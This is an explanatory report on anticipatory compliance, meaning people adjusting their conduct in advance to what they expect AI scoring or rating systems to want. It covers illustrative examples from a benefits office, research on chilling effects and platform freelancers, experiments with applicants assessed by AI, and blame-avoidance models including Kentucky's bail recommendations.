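# Anticipatory compliance with AI systems seen as authoritative

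## What anticipatory compliance means

Anticipatory compliance means adjusting one's conduct or judgement to what one expects an authority to want, before the authority gives an order or where no order binds. Examples include a civil servant who drops a proposal because she expects the minister to dislike it, and an editor who cuts a paragraph that no censor has read. Political scientists, historians and lawyers have studied the behaviour under several names, nearly always with a person or a government as the authority. Studies that treat software as the authority are newer. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, 2020) uses the term "anticipatory compliance practices" for freelancers' attempts to satisfy the algorithms that they assume govern platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr.

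The idea is harder to apply to AI because a risk score has no wishes for people to anticipate. People may instead guess at the formula behind the score, or take the score as a sign of what the managers who bought the software want. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, describes the authority as the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to a system's outputs. An output can have authority in this sense even if nobody in the organisation thinks of the software as a boss, so people who comply with an AI system are often complying indirectly with their employer.

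### Three forms in a benefits office

A hypothetical caseworker in a public benefits office uses software that gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100, which estimates the chance that the claim contains an error or fraud. The office's written guidance describes the score as advice and leaves the decision to the caseworker.

A caseworker may treat an AI system's advice as an order. Suppose a claim for housing support arrives with a score of 82. She reads the file, finds the documents in order and would have paid the claim if there were no score. She suspends the payment anyway because she takes a score that high to mean "suspend", although the guidance contains no such instruction.

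She may also adjust her conduct, before any score exists, to what she expects the system to score well. Suppose she believes that gaps in bank records push scores up. She begins to ask claimants for twelve months of statements where the rules ask for three, so that the claims she enters will score low. She does not know whether the software considers bank records at all. This is over-compliance, doing more than a rule requires in order to be safe, and the burden falls on the claimants. The freelancers whom Bucher and colleagues studied responded similarly to mechanisms they could only assume. Some undervalued their own work, and some held back from approaching clients.

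Or she may keep quiet when she disagrees. She notices that people who have recently moved house get high scores, and she suspects that the software wrongly treats moving as a sign of fraud. She leaves the on-screen box for comments on the score empty, and when her manager asks the team how well the software is working, she says it is fine. Her own view of the claims has not changed, but nobody else will learn of it.

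These are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. The obvious measure in such an office is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people depart from. Treating advice as an order lowers that rate. Shaping conduct to the score barely changes it, because by the time the score appears there is nothing left to override. Keeping quiet leaves a record that looks like agreement. An office with an excellent scoring system and candid, careful staff would also have a low override rate. The rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the caseworker's independent judgement, which is the conclusion she reached, or would have reached, without seeing the score.

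### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Carl Friedrich ran into the same measurement problem in the 1930s, while trying to explain influence. He told a story in which someone asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could name only one instance, a quarrel over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Office to change course. Friedrich thought reversals were the wrong thing to count. Officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to reverse anything. From this he drew his "rule of anticipated reactions". If a group has once forced a government to back down, it has probably also influenced many other decisions without any visible sign. Friedrich later devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government*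 (1963) to influence and the rule.

Two features of Friedrich's rule carry over well. First, it is morally neutral, since a Foreign Office that anticipates Parliament's reactions is doing roughly what it should in a democracy. Second, it guards against seeing influence wherever there is no conflict, because it requires at least one observed reversal before anyone infers influence in other cases. In the benefits office, that would mean finding a caseworker who overrode a score and then had to take the decision back. Without such a case, or some other evidence of motive, a run of decisions that match the scores does not establish anticipatory compliance.

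The idea's moral weight comes from the historian Timothy Snyder, whose *On Tyranny* (2017) opens with the lesson "Do not obey in advance". Snyder uses the term anticipatory obedience for when people "think ahead about what a more repressive government will want" and offer it unasked. The main example is Austria in March 1938, when local Nazis seized Jews and made them scrub the streets, while Austrians who were not Nazis looked on with amusement or joined in the theft of Jewish property. Snyder argues that the Nazi leadership learned from this conduct what was possible, and that the pogrom in Germany that November followed the Austrian example. He also writes that in 1941 the SS devised methods of mass killing in the Soviet Union without orders, by guessing what their superiors wanted.

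Snyder adds a feedback loop to Friedrich's account, in which the authority learns from the compliance and goes further. With AI systems, this loop can be mechanical. Yasseri and colleagues describe how decisions influenced by a system become new training data and shape its later recommendations. If caseworkers suspend every claim that scores above 80, the office's files will soon contain many high-scoring claims that ended in suspension, and a new model trained on those files will learn the pattern.

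Snyder's history is weaker evidence about motive. Neighbours who robbed Jewish homes may have been guessing at the new regime's wishes, but they may equally have just wanted the property. Acting unasked counts as anticipatory compliance only if an expectation about the authority is part of the reason. The same doubt applies, with far less at stake, to a caseworker who always distrusted claimants and now uses the score as an excuse.

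A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from permitted conduct because they fear an uncertain consequence. The idea comes from American constitutional law. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down a loyalty oath that Oklahoma imposed on teachers and other public employees. Freedom Forum's guide *Chilling Effect* quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote that such oaths have "an unmistakable tendency to chill" the free play of spirit that teachers ought to have. Punishing disloyal teachers was less of a danger than making all the others cautious.

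A later case is closer to that of the caseworker and her empty comment box. *Chilling Effect*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, describes a postal rule that required anyone who wanted to receive Communist literature to sign up for it at the post office. Signing up carried no penalty, but it created a record, and people could not be sure who might one day read it. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) because it would deter people who wanted the material but were afraid to let the government know.

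The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff brought this line of thought to the computerised workplace. In *Big Other*, Zuboff (2015) returns to her 1988 discussion of "anticipatory conformity" and explains that the term assumes a person consciously chooses to conform to escape sanctions, so what they do could differ from what they would otherwise have done. She predicts that pervasive digital monitoring will wear even this away, until people respond automatically and no longer anticipate anything. The prediction is speculative, but the distinction between choosing to conform and responding automatically is useful whether or not it proves correct, since much of what looks like submission to AI may involve no choice to submit.

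### Obedience, trust and automation bias

If the office adopts a rule that staff must suspend every claim scored above 80, a caseworker who suspends a claim scored 82 is obeying an order. Snyder's chapter moves too quickly from anticipatory obedience to Stanley Milgram's experiments, because an experimenter told Milgram's participants to give what they believed were electric shocks.

Anticipatory compliance is not always easy to distinguish from avoiding extra work. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any override, though nobody has ordered them to accept the defaults. An employee who accepts a default to save herself the paperwork is avoiding extra work.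 She complies in advance only if she accepts it because she expects that management would rather not receive her explanation.

Trust is a belief about a system's competence and reliability, and it is distinct from compliance. Yasseri and colleagues point out that employees may have to follow recommendations they distrust, and may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to determine what they do. A caseworker who suspends the claim because she thinks the software has detected something she missed is showing deference, which means replacing her own judgement with another's on a question she could have judged herself. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the software is. Anticipatory compliance is easiest to recognise when trust is missing, because what she does then clearly differs from what she thinks.

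Automation bias is the idea most easily confused with anticipatory compliance, and much of the research on people and AI concerns it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of error. People act on wrong advice, as when the caseworker suspends a valid claim because its score is high, despite payslips that prove it valid. They also miss problems the system did not flag, as when she approves a claim with a forged tenancy agreement because it scored 6. Researchers found both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks with ordinary automation, well before modern AI.

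Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook the cues that something is wrong, or they regard the system's judgement as better than their own. Neither error requires any thought about what an authority wants. The same paper reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. They seem to have been saving effort in the first case and trusting the AI in the second. In another study the paper describes, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions toward the ones it suggested, and if those opinions really changed, they were no longer hiding a disagreement.

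Automation bias is a pattern of behaviour, and anticipatory compliance is one possible reason for it. But anticipatory compliance also leads to behaviour that is not automation bias, such as submitting extra bank statements or leaving a comment box empty. Experiments that count how often people accept wrong advice will miss this behaviour.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers hold broadly four views on why people go along with automated systems. The first is that people act out of fear and uncertainty. They cannot tell what a system records or what will follow from it, so they play safe. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues against accounts that attribute chilling effects to fear of legal or privacy harm, and explains these effects as conformity to social norms. The second view is that officials follow the system to avoid blame. They make defensive decisions, choosing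 the option that protects them over the one they think best. The third is that people see the system itself as an authority and obey it much as they would obey an expert or a superior. Researchers who hold the fourth view doubt the other three, arguing that people often resist AI advice and are frequently right when they follow it.

The four views are hard to tell apart from a single decision, since all of them are compatible with a caseworker who suspends a claim at 82. They differ on what should happen when one circumstance changes and the rest stay the same. The table below shows the expected change in how often people follow the recommendation. It was made for this report and does not come from the literature, and adherents of each view might dispute one or two cells.

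| What changes | Fear and uncertainty | Avoidance of blame | Perceived authority | Deference limited or warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human replaces the AI as source | Falls, if people can ask the human what is wanted | Little change, if the human's advice gives the same cover | Rises or falls with the human's standing | Rises among people who dislike software; otherwise tracks accuracy |
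| Nobody monitors the decision | Falls sharply | Falls, since errors are harder to trace to a person | Little change | No change |
| Overriding carries no blame | Falls somewhat; other feared consequences remain | Falls sharply | Little change | No change |
| The deadline disappears | Little change | Little change | Little change | Wrong advice loses followers; sound advice keeps them |

Removing blame is the most informative of the four changes. If caseworkers keep suspending claims after a credible promise that no override will count against them, they were not doing so to avoid blame, and it becomes more likely that they see the system as authoritative or simply agree with it. Staff who have seen colleagues disciplined may not believe such a promise. Ending the monitoring is less informative, because compliance would be expected to fall whether caseworkers were acting out of fear or to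 avoid blame.

The effect of a deadline is harder to interpret, because automation bias also predicts that people with more time will check more and catch more errors, whatever they believe about authority. If extra time alone makes the errors disappear, haste explains them, and there is little reason to infer compliance of any kind. Haste does not explain the result if people use the extra time to find the error and still follow the advice.

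Workplaces rarely change one thing at a time. An office that replaces a machine's score with a senior colleague's opinion has probably also changed who sees the decision and who is accountable for it. Comparing suspensions before and after the switch therefore could not distinguish between the four views.

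## The view that fear and uncertainty make workers comply in advance

The argument that people restrain themselves before a system acts on them rests mostly on workers under algorithmic management, in which software assigns, rates, rewards or disciplines workers. In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (2023), the sociologist Diana Enriquez, who has interviewed such workers, imagines a driver for Uber or Amazon's delivery service. The app tracks the driver's location and maps a route along a street the driver knows is hazardous. Other drivers say that straying too far from the route earns a strike and too many strikes end the job. Often there is no human manager to ask, so the driver may follow the route and then spend more on car repairs than the trip paid.

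Some of this driver's compliance is ordinary obedience, because the app gave an instruction. But the driver has only heard about the penalty from others, and does not know how far they can depart from the instruction before it applies. On the fear view, this uncertainty largely takes the place of an explicit threat.

### Deterrence and conformity

Lawyers' standard explanation for this kind of caution is the chilling effect, which Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, treated as a form of deterrence. People who know their speech would be lawful also know that courts make mistakes and that even a successful defence costs money. If they are rational, they weigh these risks against the benefit of speaking and keep quiet when the risks are greater.

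The same reasoning applies to a freelance translator whose client is late with a $200 payment. The platform's rules allow her to press for the money, but she thinks there is a 2% chance that a complaint from the client will get her account wrongly suspended, and the account is worth $15,000 to her. Her expected loss is 0.02 × $15,000, or $300, so she lets the $200 go. If the true chance is only 0.2%, the expected loss is $30 and she has made a mistake, but she has no way of finding that out.

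Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that this account is too narrow and has weak empirical support. The account treats a chilling effect as the absence of something people would otherwise have said or done. Penney thinks what people do instead matters more. When they are unsure how to behave, they look for the social norm that seems to apply and follow it, often without calculation. Chen (2026), in a *Book review* of Penney's later book on the subject, compares this to passengers lining up at a bus stop. No law requires the line, but people who cut in may get scolded.

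The two accounts predict somewhat different behaviour. A deterred translator sends fewer messages to clients, while one who conforms may send just as many but write them the way she believes successful translators write. In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney describes the deterrence account as weakened but "not fully discredited", because it holds only under very specific conditions. Platform work may come closer to those conditions than most of life does, because a freelancer knows that the platform rates her, has money at stake and thinks about her rating often.

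Penney names four factors that make people more likely to restrain themselves or conform: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and power and authority. A translator faces all four when her platform gives her a score out of 100 and keeps the formula secret.

People who know that someone is watching them tend to comply with the norms of the group they identify with. For example, a translator might answer an insulting client politely because she knows that the platform stores her messages.

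Uncertainty makes a freelancer careful about many things at once. If her score falls from 94 to 88 without explanation, the cause could be a job she declined, a slow reply or a client's private rating. Since she cannot tell which, she stops declining jobs, answers messages at midnight and gives in to clients. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform that had introduced an opaque scoring algorithm to make its ratings distinguish meaningfully between freelancers. The freelancers experienced the score as a form of control but could not match their behaviour to its criteria.

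Personalisation means that a threat has more effect the more closely it targets a particular person. A general notice about policy violations worries the translator less than an email about her own account. According to Chen, Penney concludes that personalisation has the greatest chilling effect. A score is personal by design, since it describes one worker and stays with her from job to job.

A platform's power and authority over a translator depend on what it can do to her. If most of her income comes from one platform, a suspension could leave her unable to pay rent, whereas a translator with plenty of private clients can argue with less risk. The fear view therefore predicts that dependent workers will hold back more than independent ones, even when the same software rates both.

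The four factors do not settle the dispute between Penney and Schauer, because a deterrence theorist would also expect all of them to matter. Observation and personalisation raise the translator's estimate of the chance of a penalty, the platform's power raises her estimate of the loss, and uncertainty means she has to guess at both.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden revelations

To measure restraint, researchers have to count things that people did not do. Schauer conceded in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The best-known attempt to test them is *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), a study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's online surveillance.

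Penney took a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched its terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney then fitted a regression model to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (after June 2013) + β₃ × (months since June 2013)

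Here β₁ is the trend before the revelations, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop when they came out, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. Penney ran the same kind of analysis on articles that seemed unlikely to worry readers.

| Articles | Fall in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | Yes |
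| The 30 most privacy-sensitive on terrorism | About 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | About 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | About 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Yes |

Penney removed the "Hamas" article because its traffic rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With the article included, the long-term trend in monthly views did not change significantly after June 2013, but without it, the trend went from growth of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000.

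Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell 15%, which is a reason to discount the headline figures. Subtracting that fall leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. The 19% fall for domestic security articles is a smaller problem than it appears, because it shrank to 7% when Penney corrected for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next, while the fall for the terrorism articles stayed at 25%. Some readers probably avoided the terrorism articles because of the revelations, though Penney had no true control group and could not tell whether they read about the same topics elsewhere.

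There was little sign that the government prosecuted anyone for reading an encyclopedia, so these readers held back without an order and with little prospect of punishment. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Because that average is below the midpoint, it suggests that most people may not have held back at all and that a nervous minority may account for the fall. The study also does not support conformity over deterrence as an explanation, since not reading a page is the kind of absence that Schauer's theory predicts.

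### Guessing at a platform's rules

The closest study of rated workers is *Pacifying the Algorithm*, in which Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch systematically analysed the content of 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers. The freelancers undervalued their work, limited their contact with clients, kept their emotions in check and tried to stay "under the radar" so that they could remain on the platform, which the paper describes as a "shadow employer". Complying with the algorithm also took extra work.

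*Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct compliance, such as limiting outreach to clients, from indirect compliance, such as undervaluing one's work. The distinction makes sense if some behavior affects the software through other people. The platform can count how many clients a freelancer contacts, while a freelancer who charges too little pleases the client, who may then leave the good rating that she believes the algorithm rewards.

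Some of these practices are better evidence of fear than others. Freelancers with few reviews have always had a commercial reason to charge less. Trying to go unnoticed is harder to explain commercially, because people who sell their services normally want attention. A freelancer who avoids it presumably thinks the platform's attention is dangerous.

Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch also argue that freelancers "co-construct" the power of the algorithm by complying with rules that they only assume. Suppose a freelancer messages ten potential clients and her profile drops in the search results the following week. She posts a warning on a forum, and other members stop sending messages. When their profiles hold steady, they take this as confirmation, although nobody has checked what happens to freelancers who keep writing. The community now follows a rule that the platform may never have made. Unlike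 the authorities in Snyder's history, the platform need not learn anything from this compliance, because the freelancers teach the rule to one another. The forum also allows Penney's theory to apply to freelancers who work alone, because it gives them colleagues to conform to.

The argument is strongest where the freelancers guess wrong. If the platform does penalise people for sending many messages, the freelancers have discovered a power that it already had. Forum comments cannot show whether they guessed correctly, because the commenters do not know the formula either.

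The comments also do not reliably show how common the practices are. People who have just lost a good rating have more reason to post about algorithms than people whose work is going well. A few anxious members may write a large share of the comments, and some may recommend precautions they do not take themselves. The study is good evidence that anticipatory compliance with software exists, but it does not show whether most freelancers behave this way.

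Another objection is that the freelancers are simply being sensible. Rahman found that some freelancers experiment to raise their scores. Bellesia and colleagues interpret this, along with the findings of Bucher and colleagues, as a sign that workers keep some agency even when an algorithm is opaque. Cameron and Rahman's study of ride-hailing drivers and online freelancers, *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, found that workers also resist and manipulate the algorithms in ways the platforms cannot always see, which workers paralysed by fear would be unlikely to do.

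This objection is right about motive, but the behaviour it describes is still anticipatory compliance. A freelancer who shrewdly guesses what the platform rewards and changes her conduct to match is complying in advance, much as Friedrich's officials did with Parliament. The objection does show that workers can comply in advance without having stopped thinking. If they are adapting sensibly, new information about the system should change what they do.

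### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. The studies found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them, because they believe that an AI values analysis over intuition.

Goergen and colleagues first advertised the same event-planning job on Upwork in two versions, one saying that an AI would assess applications and the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those who expected an AI averaged 4.41, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. Because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the platform, they repeated the test under controlled conditions. They asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college, without telling them what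 the assessor valued. Those who expected an AI again described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59), and they were much more likely to think that the assessor put analysis first.

In another study, people who described themselves without expecting an assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. This fits the fear view, which predicts that people comply less when a human replaces the AI and least when nobody is judging them. But ambition would produce the same pattern, since applicants want the place as well as fear rejection.

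The shift could affect who gets hired. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27% of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment. They chose the cut-off themselves, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Part of the 27% is probably ordinary variation in how people answer the same questions a few days apart.

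In a test with real consequences, Goergen and colleagues asked 1,789 people to rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a research pool. People who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical attributes higher than people who expected a human. The researchers then tried to change what people believed about the algorithm. In an experiment with 2,321 participants, they asked one group to write down why their expectations of it might be wrong. This group's rankings were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who expected a human. In another experiment, they told one group that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotion and intuition. This group ranked the analytical attributes even lower than people who expected a human did.

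These two experiments are the best evidence so far that people anticipate what an AI system will reward. Nobody told the participants how to present themselves, but their self-presentation changed when their beliefs about the assessor changed. They were also responding to information, which is consistent with the sensible-adaptation objection. But they had very little information, and in the second experiment they only replaced one guess with another.

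The evidence that fear drives the effect is much weaker. In a separate study, Goergen and colleagues measured how much 1,166 participants feared negative evaluation. More fearful people did seem to adjust more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), and fear of negative evaluation was one of many traits examined. Uncertainty about the assessor has better support. In a final experiment, the effect shrank but did not disappear among participants who were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision.

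All of these effects are small. In *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, the University of St.Gallen's announcement of the research, de Bellis says that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and that our humanity is lost in the process. A shift of less than half a point on a seven-point scale does not support the claim about lost humanity. People described themselves differently to get something, but nothing in the experiments suggests that this changed them.

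### Crowdworkers and employees

Not everyone who feels watched complies. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. The more surveillance workers perceived, the less they trusted the arrangement, the less fair they thought it was and the more they worried about privacy. These judgements influenced whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. When workers felt that the system judged their work out of context, perceived surveillance reduced their trust and sense of fairness more, but raised their privacy concerns less.

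A simple fear account gives little reason to expect fairness to matter, since a penalty frightens people whether or not they think it is just. If fairness matters as much as these results suggest, two workers who face the same score and the same penalties may react in opposite ways if they disagree about whether the treatment is fair. However, the survey recorded only intentions, and a worker who intends to resist may still comply when they need the income.

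*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance at work, describes algorithmic management as now prevalent outside the gig economy, in traditional workplaces. It also cites research in which workers protect themselves by keeping their own records or working out together what the software does. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026), a study of call centres, notes that trade unions across Europe increasingly see algorithmic management as a potential threat to workers' interests.

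Most employees work under very different conditions from an Uber driver. *Algorithmic Management* cites a representative survey in Spain and Germany, which found that employers use algorithmic management software most often to schedule shifts. It also cites research describing ride-hailing as a rare case of heavy automation, with humans and software managing together almost everywhere else. An employee who dislikes her shifts can usually ask a supervisor about them, and an answer would remove some of the uncertainty that makes freelancers cautious. But the supervisor can also watch and discipline her, which may make her more cautious. Which effect is larger probably varies by workplace, and it can't be determined from the research on freelancers.

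### Being rated and being advised

The translator, the driver and the job applicant are rated by software themselves, while the caseworker in the benefits office uses software that rates claimants. A claim that scores 82 is bad news for the claimant but does not harm the caseworker. Evidence that people change their conduct to protect their own scores is therefore little help in predicting whether the caseworker will defer to a claimant's score.

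This view becomes relevant if the office also rates her. Suppose her manager receives a monthly report with every caseworker's override rate. Nobody has set a limit, but she guesses that anything above 10% will look bad, and by the third week of the month she has almost reached that figure. She would otherwise pay a claim that scores 85, but she suspends it to keep her rate down. Like the translator, she is guessing at a rule that may not exist.

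The office could test this by abolishing the report. If she then started paying such claims, concern about her rating would be the likely explanation. If she kept suspending them, she might agree with the scores, or she might fear being blamed if she paid a claim against the software's advice and the claim turned out to be fraudulent. That fear could make a caseworker hesitate over even her first override of the month.

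## The view that officials follow the system to avoid blame

On this view, officials follow recommendations because a recommendation on file makes some mistakes harder to defend than others. A caseworker may fear that an auditor will find a fraudulent payment months later, next to a score of 85. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) briefly raises the possibility that decision-makers may "try to minimise their own responsibility by following the computer's advice". Organisations had this problem long before AI, and the clearest accounts of it come from banks and government offices.

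### Banks that report too much

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The authorities deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that money launderers cannot learn the rule, and each bank has to guess which transactions it would later regret not reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks behave when regulators fine them for missing a case of laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer.

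In the model, a bank checks a transaction and gets a high or low signal of laundering, which is correct with probability δ. If a share α of all transactions is laundering, the chance that a transaction with a low signal is laundering anyway is:

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Suppose a report costs c to file, and the government has probability I of discovering unreported laundering and fining the bank F. If β₀ is the probability that a clean-looking transaction is laundering, the bank saves money by reporting even these transactions once β₀ × I × F exceeds c. In an invented example where 2% of transactions are laundering, the signal is 90% accurate, the chance of discovery is 10% and a report costs $50, β₀ is about 0.23% and the bank starts to report everything once the fine exceeds roughly $221,000. The reports are then useless to investigators because they no longer separate suspicious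 transactions from clean-looking ones.

This is anticipatory over-compliance, since no regulator asked for reports on clean transactions. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN's fines for failing to report had risen from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999.

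Those totals fit the model, but they cover only a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed both the law and the government's priorities during that period. Better data from Italy are more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, examined confidential records of inspections and of the number and quality of banks' reports. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Evidently, pressure from an authority can lead people to check more carefully, as well as to protect themselves from blame.

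### Defensive decisions in a German administration

*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) gives an example of a defensive decision, in which managers who have already made up their minds hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if things go wrong.

Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate, because people tend to under-report defensive decisions and some superiors may not have passed the survey on. However, a manager who makes a decision with a defensive component has not necessarily chosen the worse option.

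Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failure as something to learn from (a correlation of −0.31), but the survey could not establish cause and effect. A later experiment, which was better able to do so, gave 315 managers hypothetical scenarios (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025, *Coping with uncertainty*). It found that defensive decisions increased when a team felt unsafe admitting mistakes and its leader also seemed inauthentic, but that a leader who seemed authentic made up for the lack of safety.

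About 35% of the managers' own examples concerned avoiding conflict, typically with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team despite being fairly sure this would harm it, and services suffered for 16 months. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important reason, and none of the examples involved someone who was overly afraid. If officials behave similarly toward AI systems, the prospect of an awkward meeting may be enough to stop them overriding a score.

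### What an official risks by disagreeing

Once a score is on record, anyone who reviews a caseworker's mistake can ask why she ignored the score, not only whether she read the file properly. Albright, an economist who studied judges, quotes a school therapist's reaction to software that labels someone high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

A small model, with invented numbers, illustrates how this affects the decision. Suppose that the caseworker disagrees with the system, and let q be the chance that she is right. Bo is the blame she expects for a wrong override, Bf the blame she expects for wrongly following the system, and c the cost of justifying an override. Her expected costs are:

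Overriding: (1 − q) × Bo + c

Following: q × Bf

If she cares only about these costs, she overrides when the first is smaller than the second, which means when:

q > (Bo + c) / (Bo + Bf)

| Blame for a wrong override (Bo) | Blame for wrongly following (Bf) | Cost of justifying (c) | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
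| 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | She never overrides |

A claim scores 82, but she thinks it is 85% likely to be valid. Wrongly overriding the system would bring her blame of 10, wrongly following it would bring blame of 2, and overriding adds a loss of 1 either way. Her expected loss is 0.15 × 10 + 1, or 2.5, if she overrides and 0.85 × 2, or 1.7, if she follows, so she suspends the claim. If she treats every such claim this way, 85 out of 100 suspensions will affect people who were entitled to the money.

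Her 85% already allows for the possibility that the software may know something she does not. She still thinks the score is probably wrong, so she is not deferring to it. Bo and Bf are the blame she expects, and she could expect to be disciplined for an override even in an office that has never disciplined anyone for one. Her compliance is therefore anticipatory, unless she follows the score only to avoid the paperwork.

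As the last row of the table shows, if justifying an override is a greater burden than the blame for wrongly following the system, the caseworker never overrides, even when she is certain that the system is wrong. Reducing both kinds of blame can also discourage overrides. If the office lowers both from 10 to 2 and leaves the paperwork unchanged, the confidence she needs to override rises from 55% to 75%, because the paperwork is now a larger burden relative to the blame.

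The 50% benchmark is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful. If paying a fraudulent claim does more damage than delaying a valid one, even a careful caseworker with no fear of blame would want to be more than 50% sure that a claim is valid before paying it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a more general version of the blame-avoidance idea, in which a recommendation can change what a decision-maker wants to do as well as what she believes.

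### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

To test whether recommendations change decisions in this way, researchers need a case in which officials received a recommendation but no new information, and Kentucky came close to providing one. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, the state has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. By 2011 it had a checklist that assigned points for factors such as earlier failures to appear in court and sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. A court employee described each case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

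In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while the method of scoring risk stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasoned that if judges used the tool only as information, a recommendation based on a risk level they already knew would not change their decisions, but that they would release more people if the recommendation made it easier to defend a release that turned out badly.

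Judges granted lenient bail more often once the law recommended it for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of these defendants who received it rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, from a base of 31%. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, and this might have caused some of the increase. But Albright estimated that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though a low-risk label would have told judges very little about them.

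So a recommendation can change decisions without giving anyone new information. Albright infers from the pattern that blame is the reason, but writes more cautiously in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". Paperwork is an unlikely explanation, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk". But the recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have wanted to do what lawmakers preferred. Because the recommendation was not binding, those judges would still have been complying in advance, but with lawmakers and for reasons other than blame.

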